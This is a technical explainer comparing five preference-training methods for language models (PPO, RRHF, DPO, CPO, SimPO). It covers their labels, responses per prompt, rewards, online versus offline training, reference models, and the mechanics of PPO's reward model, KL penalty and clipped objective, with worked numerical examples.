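# PPO, DPO, SimPO, CPO and RRHF compared: labels, responses per prompt, reward, online or offline training, and the reference model

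## The five methods and the five questions that separate them

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Rank Responses to align Human Feedback (RRHF), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) are methods for training a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers apply them to a model that has already learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and, in most cases, to follow instructions from a smaller set of example answers. Such a model can produce both good and bad answers to the same question, and preference training makes the good ones more likely.

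The five methods differ in the labels they need, the number of responses they compare, what they use as a reward, whether they train on fresh or stored responses, and whether they need a frozen copy of the starting model. Some of these differences are in the objective, the formula that training maximises or minimises. Others are conventions that later users kept from the first paper on the method. Users can change these conventions freely, but changing the objective produces a different method.

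### What a language model assigns to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x (a question or an instruction) and the tokens produced so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey of the field, write this as

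π_θ(y | x) = ∏ₜ π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The symbol π_θ denotes the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model under training, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

Multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability of the response, log π_θ(y | x), because logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the product is 0.1. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and they add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response.

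A long response tends to have a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality, because each token adds a term that is zero or negative. If every token has probability 0.5, the log-probability is −69 for 100 tokens and −139 for 200, but the average per token is −0.69 in both cases. RRHF and SimPO use the average, a step known as length normalisation, while DPO and CPO use the sum.

### Why imitation is not enough

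Developers usually teach a model to answer instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses. For this stage of training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

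SFT has no measure of quality beyond the choice of examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that its update gives every token of every example the same weight. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) studies summarization, where an invented fact is a serious error and an unusual synonym is a trivial one. The SFT objective has no term that separates the two. It also pushes the model to put probability on every human example, including the careless ones.

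Imitating human examples can also limit the quality of a model's output. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared human translations from a respected dataset with the output of GPT-4 and of ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For translation into English, ALMA's version scored higher than the human one in 73% of cases on one automatic metric and 60% on another. Both metrics were neural networks rather than human judges, and for translation out of English the human versions still scored higher on average. Even so, the results show that a human-written example is not always the best available target.

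Better examples would raise the limit on the model's quality, but they would not teach it to tell a good answer from a slightly worse one. Suppose two summaries of a news story are identical, except that one gives the wrong year for the event. SFT on the correct summary raises the probability of the tokens the two share, so the wrong summary may well become more likely too. The training data don't include the wrong summary, so nothing in them shows that the year matters. Xu and colleagues make the same argument about good but imperfect translations, which they say a model needs to see as examples to avoid.

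Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of summaries, and people preferred its output to the human-written summary 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, reached 43%. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation.

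### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The basic unit of such data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response (y_w, for "winning") and a rejected response (y_l, for "losing"). Pairs are also practical because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

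People do not always agree on the winner, however. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A preference label is therefore better understood as the outcome of a chance process than as a fact about the two responses, and most of the methods rest on a simple model of that process, the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), it goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952 and now serves as a proxy for human preferences whose underlying reward nobody can observe. The model assumes that every response has a numerical reward r, and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other:

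P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a reward gap of 1, σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the predicted probability that a judge picks y_w is 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0. Adding the same number to every reward therefore doesn't change the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of their reward model's scores in this way so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average.

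A single score per response is a strong assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways in which real judgements violate it. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. Different annotators may also want different things, and a single reward then describes none of them well.

DPO, CPO, SimPO and the reward model usually used with PPO all put a reward gap into the Bradley-Terry formula, but they define the reward r differently. RRHF does not use the formula because it needs only the order of the responses.

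### KL divergence

Training a model for a high reward can change it a lot from its starting point. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's distribution over responses and another distribution, usually that of a reference model. A reference model is a frozen copy of the model, typically taken after SFT. To estimate the divergence, researchers sample responses from the policy, subtract each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy, and average the differences.

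The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. It grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. If only two responses were possible and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, a policy that gave them 0.9 and 0.1 would have a divergence of 0.37. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence would be 0.64.

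Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, since its scores may be unreliable on other text.

### The five methods in order of appearance

PPO, the oldest of the five, began as a general method of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They argued that the simpler methods of the time used data poorly, while the more reliable alternative, trust region policy optimization, was relatively complicated. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune language models on human preferences, with summarisation among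 the tasks. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with much larger summarisation models, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to general instructions in 2022. Their procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages: SFT, training a reward model on human comparisons, and PPO against that model's scores.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues followed with *RRHF* in April 2023. They objected that PPO is sensitive to its settings and keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect. RRHF keeps one or two. It ranks several responses to a prompt by the policy's own log-probabilities and corrects the ranking where it conflicts with the labels.

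Rafailov and colleagues published DPO a month later, in May 2023. They considered RLHF complex and often unstable, and replaced the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with one loss on preference pairs.

Xu and colleagues introduced CPO for machine translation in January 2024. They pointed to shortcomings in SFT and also objected that DPO doubles memory and processing time, because it has to store and run two models where SFT needs one.

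*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, May 2024) also objects to the extra memory and compute that DPO's reference model requires. Its second objection is that DPO computes a response's reward from both the policy and the reference model, whereas generation depends only on the policy's log-probabilities.

The four later methods all train with fewer models than PPO. RRHF removes the value model and the reference model, while DPO removes the value model and the separate reward model. CPO and SimPO start from DPO and also remove the reference model. Only experiments can show whether these simpler methods train better models.

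### The five questions

Five questions bring out the differences.

1. What labels does the method need? A label can be a choice between two responses, a ranking of several, or a score for each. A person or a machine can supply it.
2. How many responses to one prompt does the method compare?
3. What serves as the reward? An explicit reward comes from something other than the policy, such as a reward model, a metric or a person. An implicit reward is a number computed from the policy's own probabilities, with or without those of a reference model.
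4. Does the policy train on fresh or stored responses? In online training, generation and scoring go on while training runs. In offline training, the responses come from a fixed set that somebody collected beforehand.
5. Does the method need a reference model?

The second question is about what we can call the response ratio, which is how many responses to one prompt enter one training example, and how many of them count as preferred and how many as rejected. A preference pair has a ratio of 1:1. The literature has no fixed term for this. Wang and colleagues sort reward signals into pointwise, pairwise and listwise ones, while Yuan and colleagues write k for the number of responses. The comparison table of Raheja and Pochhi has columns for the reference model and for online or offline data, but none for the number of responses. The response ratio is different from the probability ratios in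 the formulas of PPO and DPO, which compare two models on the same response.

A ratio of preferred to rejected responses can mislead when a prompt has more than two responses. With four ranked responses, the best is preferred to three others, the second-best to two, and the third-best to one. RRHF learns from all six comparisons, so "k responses" describes it better than "1:3".

The table describes each method as in its original paper, except for PPO, where it follows Ouyang and colleagues because the 2017 PPO paper trained no language models. A "supervised term" is an SFT loss on the preferred or best response, added to the preference loss.

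| Method | Labels | Responses per training example | Reward | Training | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Pairs or rankings for the reward model; prompts alone for the policy | One, sampled from the policy | Score from a learned reward model | Online | Yes |
| RRHF | Scores or rankings | k | Average log-probability, in a ranking loss plus a supervised term | Offline by default | No |
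| DPO | Pairs | 1:1 | Log-ratio of policy and reference model | Offline | Yes |
| CPO | Pairs | 1:1 | Summed log-probability, plus a supervised term | Offline | No |
| SimPO | Pairs | 1:1 | Average log-probability, with a margin | Offline | No |

Several of these entries, most clearly "offline", describe customary use and do not follow from the objective. The experiments in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) include DPO and SimPO and vary both the source of the responses, offline or online, and their number, two or four per prompt. Winata and colleagues classify RRHF as online, although Yuan and colleagues by default sample all responses before training starts. The classification has some basis, because Yuan and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the same loss but samples new responses from the policy as it learns.

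The number of responses per prompt can also vary. Meng and colleagues write RRHF's objective for a single pair (k = 2), and Rafailov and colleagues derive a form of DPO for full rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses.

PPO's row includes a learned reward model and a frozen reference model, which are customary but not part of the algorithm. PPO needs only a number for each outcome, and in the robot and game tasks of 2017 that number came from the task itself. The original algorithm also had no frozen copy of the starting model. It limits each update by comparing the policy with its own state just before that update, so the point of comparison moves forward every round. The fixed reference model belongs to the KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, following earlier work, added to the reward. In DPO, the reference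 model's probabilities are part of the loss, so removing them changes the objective.

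## What labels each method needs, and how many responses to a prompt

### Four kinds of label

Training data can be labeled with choices between two responses, rankings or scores. It can also consist only of prompts, without labels, which is enough when a reward model can score the policy's responses.

Scores are easy to convert into pairs, because sorting them gives a ranking and any two responses in a ranking form a pair. Converting pairs back into scores requires fitting a model, such as the reward model in PPO. Developers therefore often start from scores even when a method needs only pairs.

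In PPO, only the reward model needs labels, and the policy then trains on prompts alone. The other four methods use their labels in a single stage of preference training. DPO, CPO and SimPO need scores, if there are any, only to choose the pairs before training starts.

Judges still disagree when they compare more than two responses at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues compared texts four at a time. They agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. The InstructGPT contractors' 73% agreement was for choices between two responses, where guessing would give 50%. The 60% and 73% rates are therefore both a little under halfway between guessing and full agreement.

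### How the papers built their data

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, which would give about 200,000 pairs even if every ranking had only four responses. Ranking nine responses is also quicker than judging 36 pairs separately.

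However, the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single update and averaging over them. This also saved computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once.

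The contractors also gave each response an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and marked faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only the pairs. The PPO stage used a separate set of 31,000 prompts, all from users of OpenAI's API, with no human labels.

Yuan and colleagues built their RRHF data from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each prompt has one reply that people preferred and one they rejected. They added four responses sampled from the model they were about to train, then scored all six with a reward model trained on the same dataset. RRHF uses all 15 pairs of these responses.

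So the labels in these experiments are machine scores, although the dataset records human choices. The reward model gave the higher score to the human-preferred reply in only 68.5% of test pairs. Yuan and colleagues also ran an experiment without any human labelling, in which ChatGPT scored responses from four language models, including ChatGPT itself.

For CPO, Xu and colleagues collected three translations of each sentence: one by a human translator, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they wanted to improve. They scored each translation with two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and averaged the two scores. They used the highest-scoring translation as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response, and dropped the third. With about 2,000 sentences for each of ten translation directions, this gave about 20,000 pairs. They also had 1,000 pairs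 labelled by people, but these covered only two directions and had a minimal effect on the results.

Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training data and later to grade the model, so the model could have learned to score well on them without translating better. To test this, they rebuilt the dataset using only one metric at a time. The final scores changed by less than half a point on either metric, though each metric's highest score went to the model trained on data chosen with that metric. Bilingual readers also rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, produced by the model before and after CPO training, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16.

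Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on two kinds of data. In the Base setting, they trained on UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. In the Instruct setting, they kept only UltraFeedback's prompts and sampled five new responses to each from the model they were about to train. They then scored the five with a ranking model called PairRM and trained only on the pair formed by the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

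The number of responses collected can therefore be quite different from the number used in the loss. SimPO's loss uses one pair, so its response ratio is 1:1 whether that pair came from two, five or fifty candidates.

### One prompt with four scored responses

Suppose four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6. They make six pairs, written with the higher-scoring response first: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The table shows what each method uses from this example.

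| Method | What it trains on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: reward model | All six pairs | The size of the score gaps |
| PPO: policy | The prompt | All four responses and their scores |
| RRHF | All six pairs, and A as an example to imitate | The size of the score gaps |
| DPO and SimPO, best against worst | A over D | B and C, and the size of the gap |
| CPO, best against worst | A over D, and A as an example to imitate | B and C, and the size of the gap |
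| DPO and SimPO, all pairs | All six pairs | The size of the score gaps |
| CPO, all pairs | All six pairs, with the winner of each as an example to imitate | The size of the score gaps |

RRHF would train the same way on scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 as on the scores above, because it uses only their order. Yuan and colleagues chose this design because they considered comparisons easier to learn than absolute values. As a result, the preference for B over C, with a gap of 0.3, counts as much as the preference for A over D, with a gap of 1.5.

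Training with DPO or SimPO on all six pairs doesn't change the objective, since each example is still one pair. But it pushes the middle responses in both directions, because B wins twice and loses once, while C wins once and loses twice. A prompt with six pairs also counts six times as much as a prompt with one, unless the developer averages over the pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for their reward model.

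CPO's supervised term trains the policy to imitate the preferred response in every pair. With only the best-worst pair, the policy imitates A. With all six pairs from the full ranking, it imitates A three times, B twice and C once, even though the judge placed B and C below A. RRHF also learns from all six pairs, but it imitates only A.

PPO's policy is the only one of the five that never trains on A, B, C or D. The reward model learns from them and then scores the responses the policy generates. If A is an excellent answer by a human expert, RRHF and CPO can train the policy to imitate it, whereas PPO can only reward the policy when it happens to generate something similar. Yuan and colleagues count this as an advantage of RRHF, which can use good and bad responses from any source.

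One reason to prefer the best-worst pair is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, its label is the most likely to be right, while labels for the pairs in the middle are much less reliable. Suppose that the four scores are the true rewards and that people, rather than a machine, supply the labels. The predicted chance that a judge prefers A to D is σ(1.5), or 82%, but the chance that a judge prefers B to C is only σ(0.3), or 57%. If people judged the six pairs separately, they would reverse about two of them on average.

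Sorting responses by machine score hides this problem because it always gives a consistent order, including for B and C. That order can still differ from the one people would choose.

### How good the best response is

The best response is likely to be better when there are several to choose from. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal for RRHF. They used LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reward model that labelled the data also graded the results. All its scores were negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

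| Starting model | Responses used in training | Average score of the best training response | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Two from the dataset | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | Four varied samples from the model | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | Both, six in total | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| LLaMA | Two from the dataset | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Both, six in total | −1.27 | −1.34 |

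In every row, the trained model scores slightly below the average score of the best response to each prompt in its training data. The average over all the training responses is a much worse predictor of the result. For LLaMA with six responses, that average was −2.18 because LLaMA's own samples were poor, but the trained model scored −1.34.

Alpaca scored −1.18 before this training, so training on the dataset's own two responses made it worse by this measure, even though people had labelled one of them as preferred. A preference label only marks one response as better than the other, and both can be worse than what the model already writes.

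Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best. Alpaca scored −0.97 without further training when it wrote four responses to every prompt. RRHF does this extra work while preparing the training data, so the trained model needs to write only one response and does nearly as well.

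When Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses from the trained model and trained again, the model fell further behind the best training response. The best response improved to −0.77 in the second round and −0.65 in the third, but the trained model improved only to −0.96 and −0.94, so the gap between them grew from 0.07 to 0.29.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the responses other than the best one are needed by removing the ranking loss, which left only imitation of the best response. With a less varied set of samples, this lowered the score from −1.03 to −1.14. Imitation alone gained 0.04 over the untrained Alpaca, compared with 0.15 for imitation with ranking. Three runs of the standard setup differed by up to 0.04, so the gain from imitation alone may be noise, but the gain from ranking is probably real.

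*Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a paper from NVIDIA, compares training on two and on four responses per prompt, using stored data and keeping everything else the same. The training objectives are related to DPO and extend naturally to more than two responses. One large reward model both supplies the training labels and scores the finished models, so the models are tested by the same standard used to train them.

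They found no significant improvement from using four responses per prompt instead of two. With the better of their two objectives, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the version it started from in 69.1% of comparisons with two responses and 70.2% with four. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 78.7% to 77.1%. On a second set of prompts, the changes were half a percentage point or less.

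The RRHF and NVIDIA results seem to conflict because the two experiments changed different things. When Yuan and colleagues went from two responses to six, they also raised the quality of the best one. In the NVIDIA experiments, the preferred response in the two-response data was already the best of several samples, so going to four mostly added more responses to compare it with. The evidence so far favours sampling many candidates, but gives little reason to put more than two of them into the loss. The second conclusion comes from DPO-family objectives and may not hold for RRHF.

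Finding the best candidate also requires a good scorer. Meng and colleagues repeated their Instruct experiments with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of PairRM, and report significantly better results with the same SimPO objective. So when a paper compares two methods on data from different scorers, some of the difference in results may come from the scorers.

The choice of prompts also affects results. In the NVIDIA setup, a model trained on prompts from real users did better than one trained on synthetic prompts when tested on other prompts from the same source as the user prompts. This is expected but easy to overlook when comparing published results. MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, hardly showed the effect because its scores fluctuated so much in the same experiment.

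### Which response to reject

After choosing the preferred response, the developer has to choose a response to compare it with. Xu et al. and Meng et al. both use the lowest-scoring candidate. The NVIDIA researchers pair the best response with a random one from the remaining samples. They did not test this against other choices, and they list how to construct preference data as a question for future work.

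The lowest-scoring response gives the most reliable label, as the Bradley-Terry calculation showed. But if it is very bad, the policy may already give it a low probability, in which case the policy learns little from the comparison. A response that scores just below the preferred one is more informative but is also more likely to be mislabeled.

In the clearest test, from the CPO paper, Xu and colleagues kept the preferred translations and replaced each rejected translation with a damaged copy of the preferred one. They deleted each word with a probability of 15% and swapped neighbouring words with a probability of 30%. They then trained the same model on these pairs and compared it with the version trained on natural rejected translations, which were complete translations by a person or a strong model.

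| Direction and metric | Before CPO | Damaged rejected translations | Natural rejected translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English, KIWI-XXL | 82.66 | 83.13 | 85.74 |
| From English, XCOMET | 92.76 | 92.80 | 94.05 |
| Into English, KIWI-XXL | 81.50 | 82.18 | 82.43 |
| Into English, XCOMET | 86.74 | 88.23 | 89.11 |

For translation out of English, the damaged copies raised the KIWI-XXL score by only about half a point, compared with three points for natural rejected translations. For translation into English, they raised it by 0.68 points, compared with 0.93 for the natural ones.

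The decline meets Xu and colleagues' own standard for a meaningful difference only in translation out of English, although they describe it as substantial in both directions. They consider a gain of at least 1.24 points on either metric to have at least an 80% chance of matching human judgement. The differences between natural and damaged data are 2.61 and 1.25 points out of English, which meet that threshold, and 0.25 and 0.88 points into English, which do not.

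Scrambled sentences are probably too easy, which would explain the result out of English. A good translation model already assigns them a low probability, and training it to avoid missing words doesn't teach it to avoid a slightly wrong term. This doesn't explain why the damaged copies worked so much better into English. The supervised term may be the reason, because it trains the model to imitate the preferred translation whatever the rejected one looks like. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations alone raised the XCOMET score into English from 86.74 to 88.40, slightly more than CPO did with damaged copies. Out of English, the same fine-tuning lowered the score a little. The damaged copies may therefore have contributed very little in either direction.

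The test also compares only competent translations with scrambled ones. It shows that a rejected response can be too artificial, but not whether the second-best response would be a better choice than the worst. The answer could well differ between five samples from one chat model, as in SimPO's data, and three translations, one by a person and two by strong systems.

### Using the size of the gap

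All five methods normally discard the gaps between scores when they train on pairs or rankings, and this can hide important differences. In the earlier example, A over B (0.9 and 0.4) is a choice between two fairly good responses. If an acceptable response needed a score of at least 0.2, C over D (0.1 and −0.6) would be a choice between two unacceptable ones. The preference labels don't distinguish these cases. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that it makes sense to imitate both responses in the first case and to forget both in the second.

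Preferences also reveal little about the size of large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 leads to a reversed label about once in 150 comparisons, and a gap of 8 about once in 3,000. Telling these gaps apart from choices alone would take thousands of labels, while a single accurate rating of each response would be enough. For known methods that use only preferences, the amount of data needed to guarantee good results grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that with sufficiently accurate ratings, it grows only polynomially.

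Their proposal is to keep the preference pair and add the rating gap to it. One of their methods, Rating DPO (RDPO), changes the probability that DPO assigns to the observed preference:

P = σ(implicit reward gap − c × rating gap)

The implicit reward gap is the difference between the policy's rewards for y_w and y_l, as in ordinary DPO. The developer sets c higher the more they trust the ratings, and c = 0 gives ordinary DPO. With c = 1, the loss subtracts 1.5 from the gap for A over D and 0.3 from the gap for B over C, so the first gap must be 1.2 larger than the second to reach the same loss. SimPO also subtracts a margin, but it is the same for every pair.

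A second method, ML-RDPO, keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty for the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap. The penalty applies whether the policy separates two responses too much or too little. A pair without ratings can still contribute the ordinary DPO loss. In one experiment, ML-RDPO did better than DPO even though only half of the pairs had ratings.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which includes machine ratings of its responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on two sets of instructions. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and instruction set, and second or third in the others. Methods that used only preferences, including DPO and SimPO, did less well.

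They also deliberately swapped the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. Performance fell quickly as the share of swapped scores grew when c was high, but hardly changed when c was a quarter as large. Ratings can therefore be useful even when many are wrong, as long as the developer doesn't trust them too much.

The comparison with DPO and SimPO is less certain than it may appear. Viano and colleagues tried five values of the setting that determines c on one of the three models, then used the best value for all three. They ran most of the competing methods with only one standard value of DPO's main setting and of the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Meng and colleagues found that tuning such settings is crucial for all the offline methods they tested, including DPO and SimPO.

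However, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* tests an objective that trains the policy to match the gap between two scores, and it did no better than DPO, which used only the preferences. The scores came from the same reward model that graded the results, so they were exact, which should be the ideal case for using gaps. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on gaps beat its starting point in 69.1% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 72.8% on the other, against 70.5% and 71.6% for DPO. At 70 billion parameters, DPO was ahead on both.

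Viano and colleagues also tested a version of this objective and found it hard to tune, so the value of ratings seems to depend heavily on how the loss uses them. Adding ratings also changes the method, because RDPO and ML-RDPO have different objectives from DPO. With any of the three pairwise methods, a developer can sample more candidates or use a better scorer to choose the pair without changing the objective.

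## PPO: a separately learned reward

Developers who use PPO first fit a reward model to preference pairs. They then repeat a cycle in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The steps below follow the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. Instead of probabilities for the next token, it produces a single number, r_φ(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y, where φ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. For each preference pair, training minimises

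L(φ) = −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label under the Bradley-Terry model. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point lower. Pairs that the reward model already separates well have little effect on its training, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap (the preferred score minus the rejected score) has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 for a gap of 0 but only 0.12 for a gap of 2.

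For InstructGPT, OpenAI used one reward model of 6 billion parameters with policies of every size. According to Wang and colleagues, larger reward models of up to 175 billion parameters reached a lower loss on held-out comparisons but were unstable and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

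### Scoring a response and subtracting the KL penalty

The policy now receives a prompt x and generates a response y. The reward model, whose parameters no longer change, gives it a score R(x, y). The reward used for training is this score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_θ is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the score is 1.5 and the log-ratio is 2, so the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write this response. With β = 0.1, the penalised reward is 1.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.3.

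If the policy is less likely than the reference model to write a response, the log-ratio is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. With a log-ratio of −2, the same score would give a reward of 1.7. The average log-ratio over many responses from the policy is the KL divergence, so the penalty discourages the policy from moving toward text that the reward model scores unreliably. Ouyang and colleagues kept β fixed, while Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it during training.

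### Estimating the advantage with a value model

A reward of 1.3 is good if the policy usually gets 1.0 on that prompt, but poor if it usually gets 2.0. The value model takes the prompt as input and estimates the penalised reward the policy usually gets on it. The advantage, A, is the reward received minus this estimate. If the estimate is 1.0, the advantage is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3.

The simplest update would raise each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Two responses with rewards of 1.3 and 0.8 would then both become more likely, and the policy would favour the first only because its increase was larger. Subtracting a baseline of 1.0 from each reward gives advantages of 0.3 and −0.2, so the update raises the first response's log-probability and lowers the second's.

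Subtracting the prediction makes individual updates much less noisy, which matters because each update uses only a small sample of responses. It doesn't change the direction of the update on average. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so giving every response the same extra weight has no net effect.

The value model learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that followed. In the example, the squared difference is 0.3² = 0.09.

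### Updating the policy with the clipped objective

Generating responses is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first of these, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

where π_old is the policy as it stood when it generated the batch. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it as the updates proceed. For each response, PPO maximises

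min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratio for the example response has risen to 1.3, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. PPO uses the smaller term, 0.36. This term stays the same if the policy raises the response's probability further, so the response no longer contributes to the update.

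The table shows this case and three others.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Term used | Effect on the response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | Pushes it up |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.16 | None |
| −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.26 | Pushes it down |

In the second and fourth rows, the policy has made a good response less likely or a bad one more likely. Taking the smaller term keeps the full correction in these cases. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further in the right direction. It doesn't stop the ratio from leaving the range, since updates on other responses can still move it.

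Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Limiting the updates with a KL penalty instead gave 0.74 at best. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because training on one task ended with a score far below the random policy's. These experiments used tiny networks, not language models, but Yuan and colleagues also used ε = 0.2 when they trained language models with PPO for comparison with RRHF.

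### The recent copy and the reference model

PPO therefore compares the policy with two earlier versions of itself, in similar-looking formulas. The clipped ratio uses π_old, which PPO replaces each time the policy generates a new batch, and the KL penalty uses π_ref, which normally stays the same throughout training.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not how much it changes in total. If a response's probability grew by a factor of 1.2 in every round, each round would stay within the clipping range, but after 11 rounds the response would be 7.4 times as likely as at the start. This corresponds to the log-ratio of 2 in the example. The KL penalty applies to this total change.

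Either limit can also work without the other. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their PPO experiments, so only clipping restrained the policy. The reference model also doesn't have to stay frozen. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) updated it slowly as a moving average of the policy's parameters, and listed this among the main factors behind PPO's best results.

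### Treating each token as an action

The calculation so far treats the whole response as one action with one reward, one advantage and one ratio. Language-model implementations usually treat each token as a separate action. The value model makes a prediction before each token, based on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Every token gets a KL penalty, but the reward model's score is added only at the last token.

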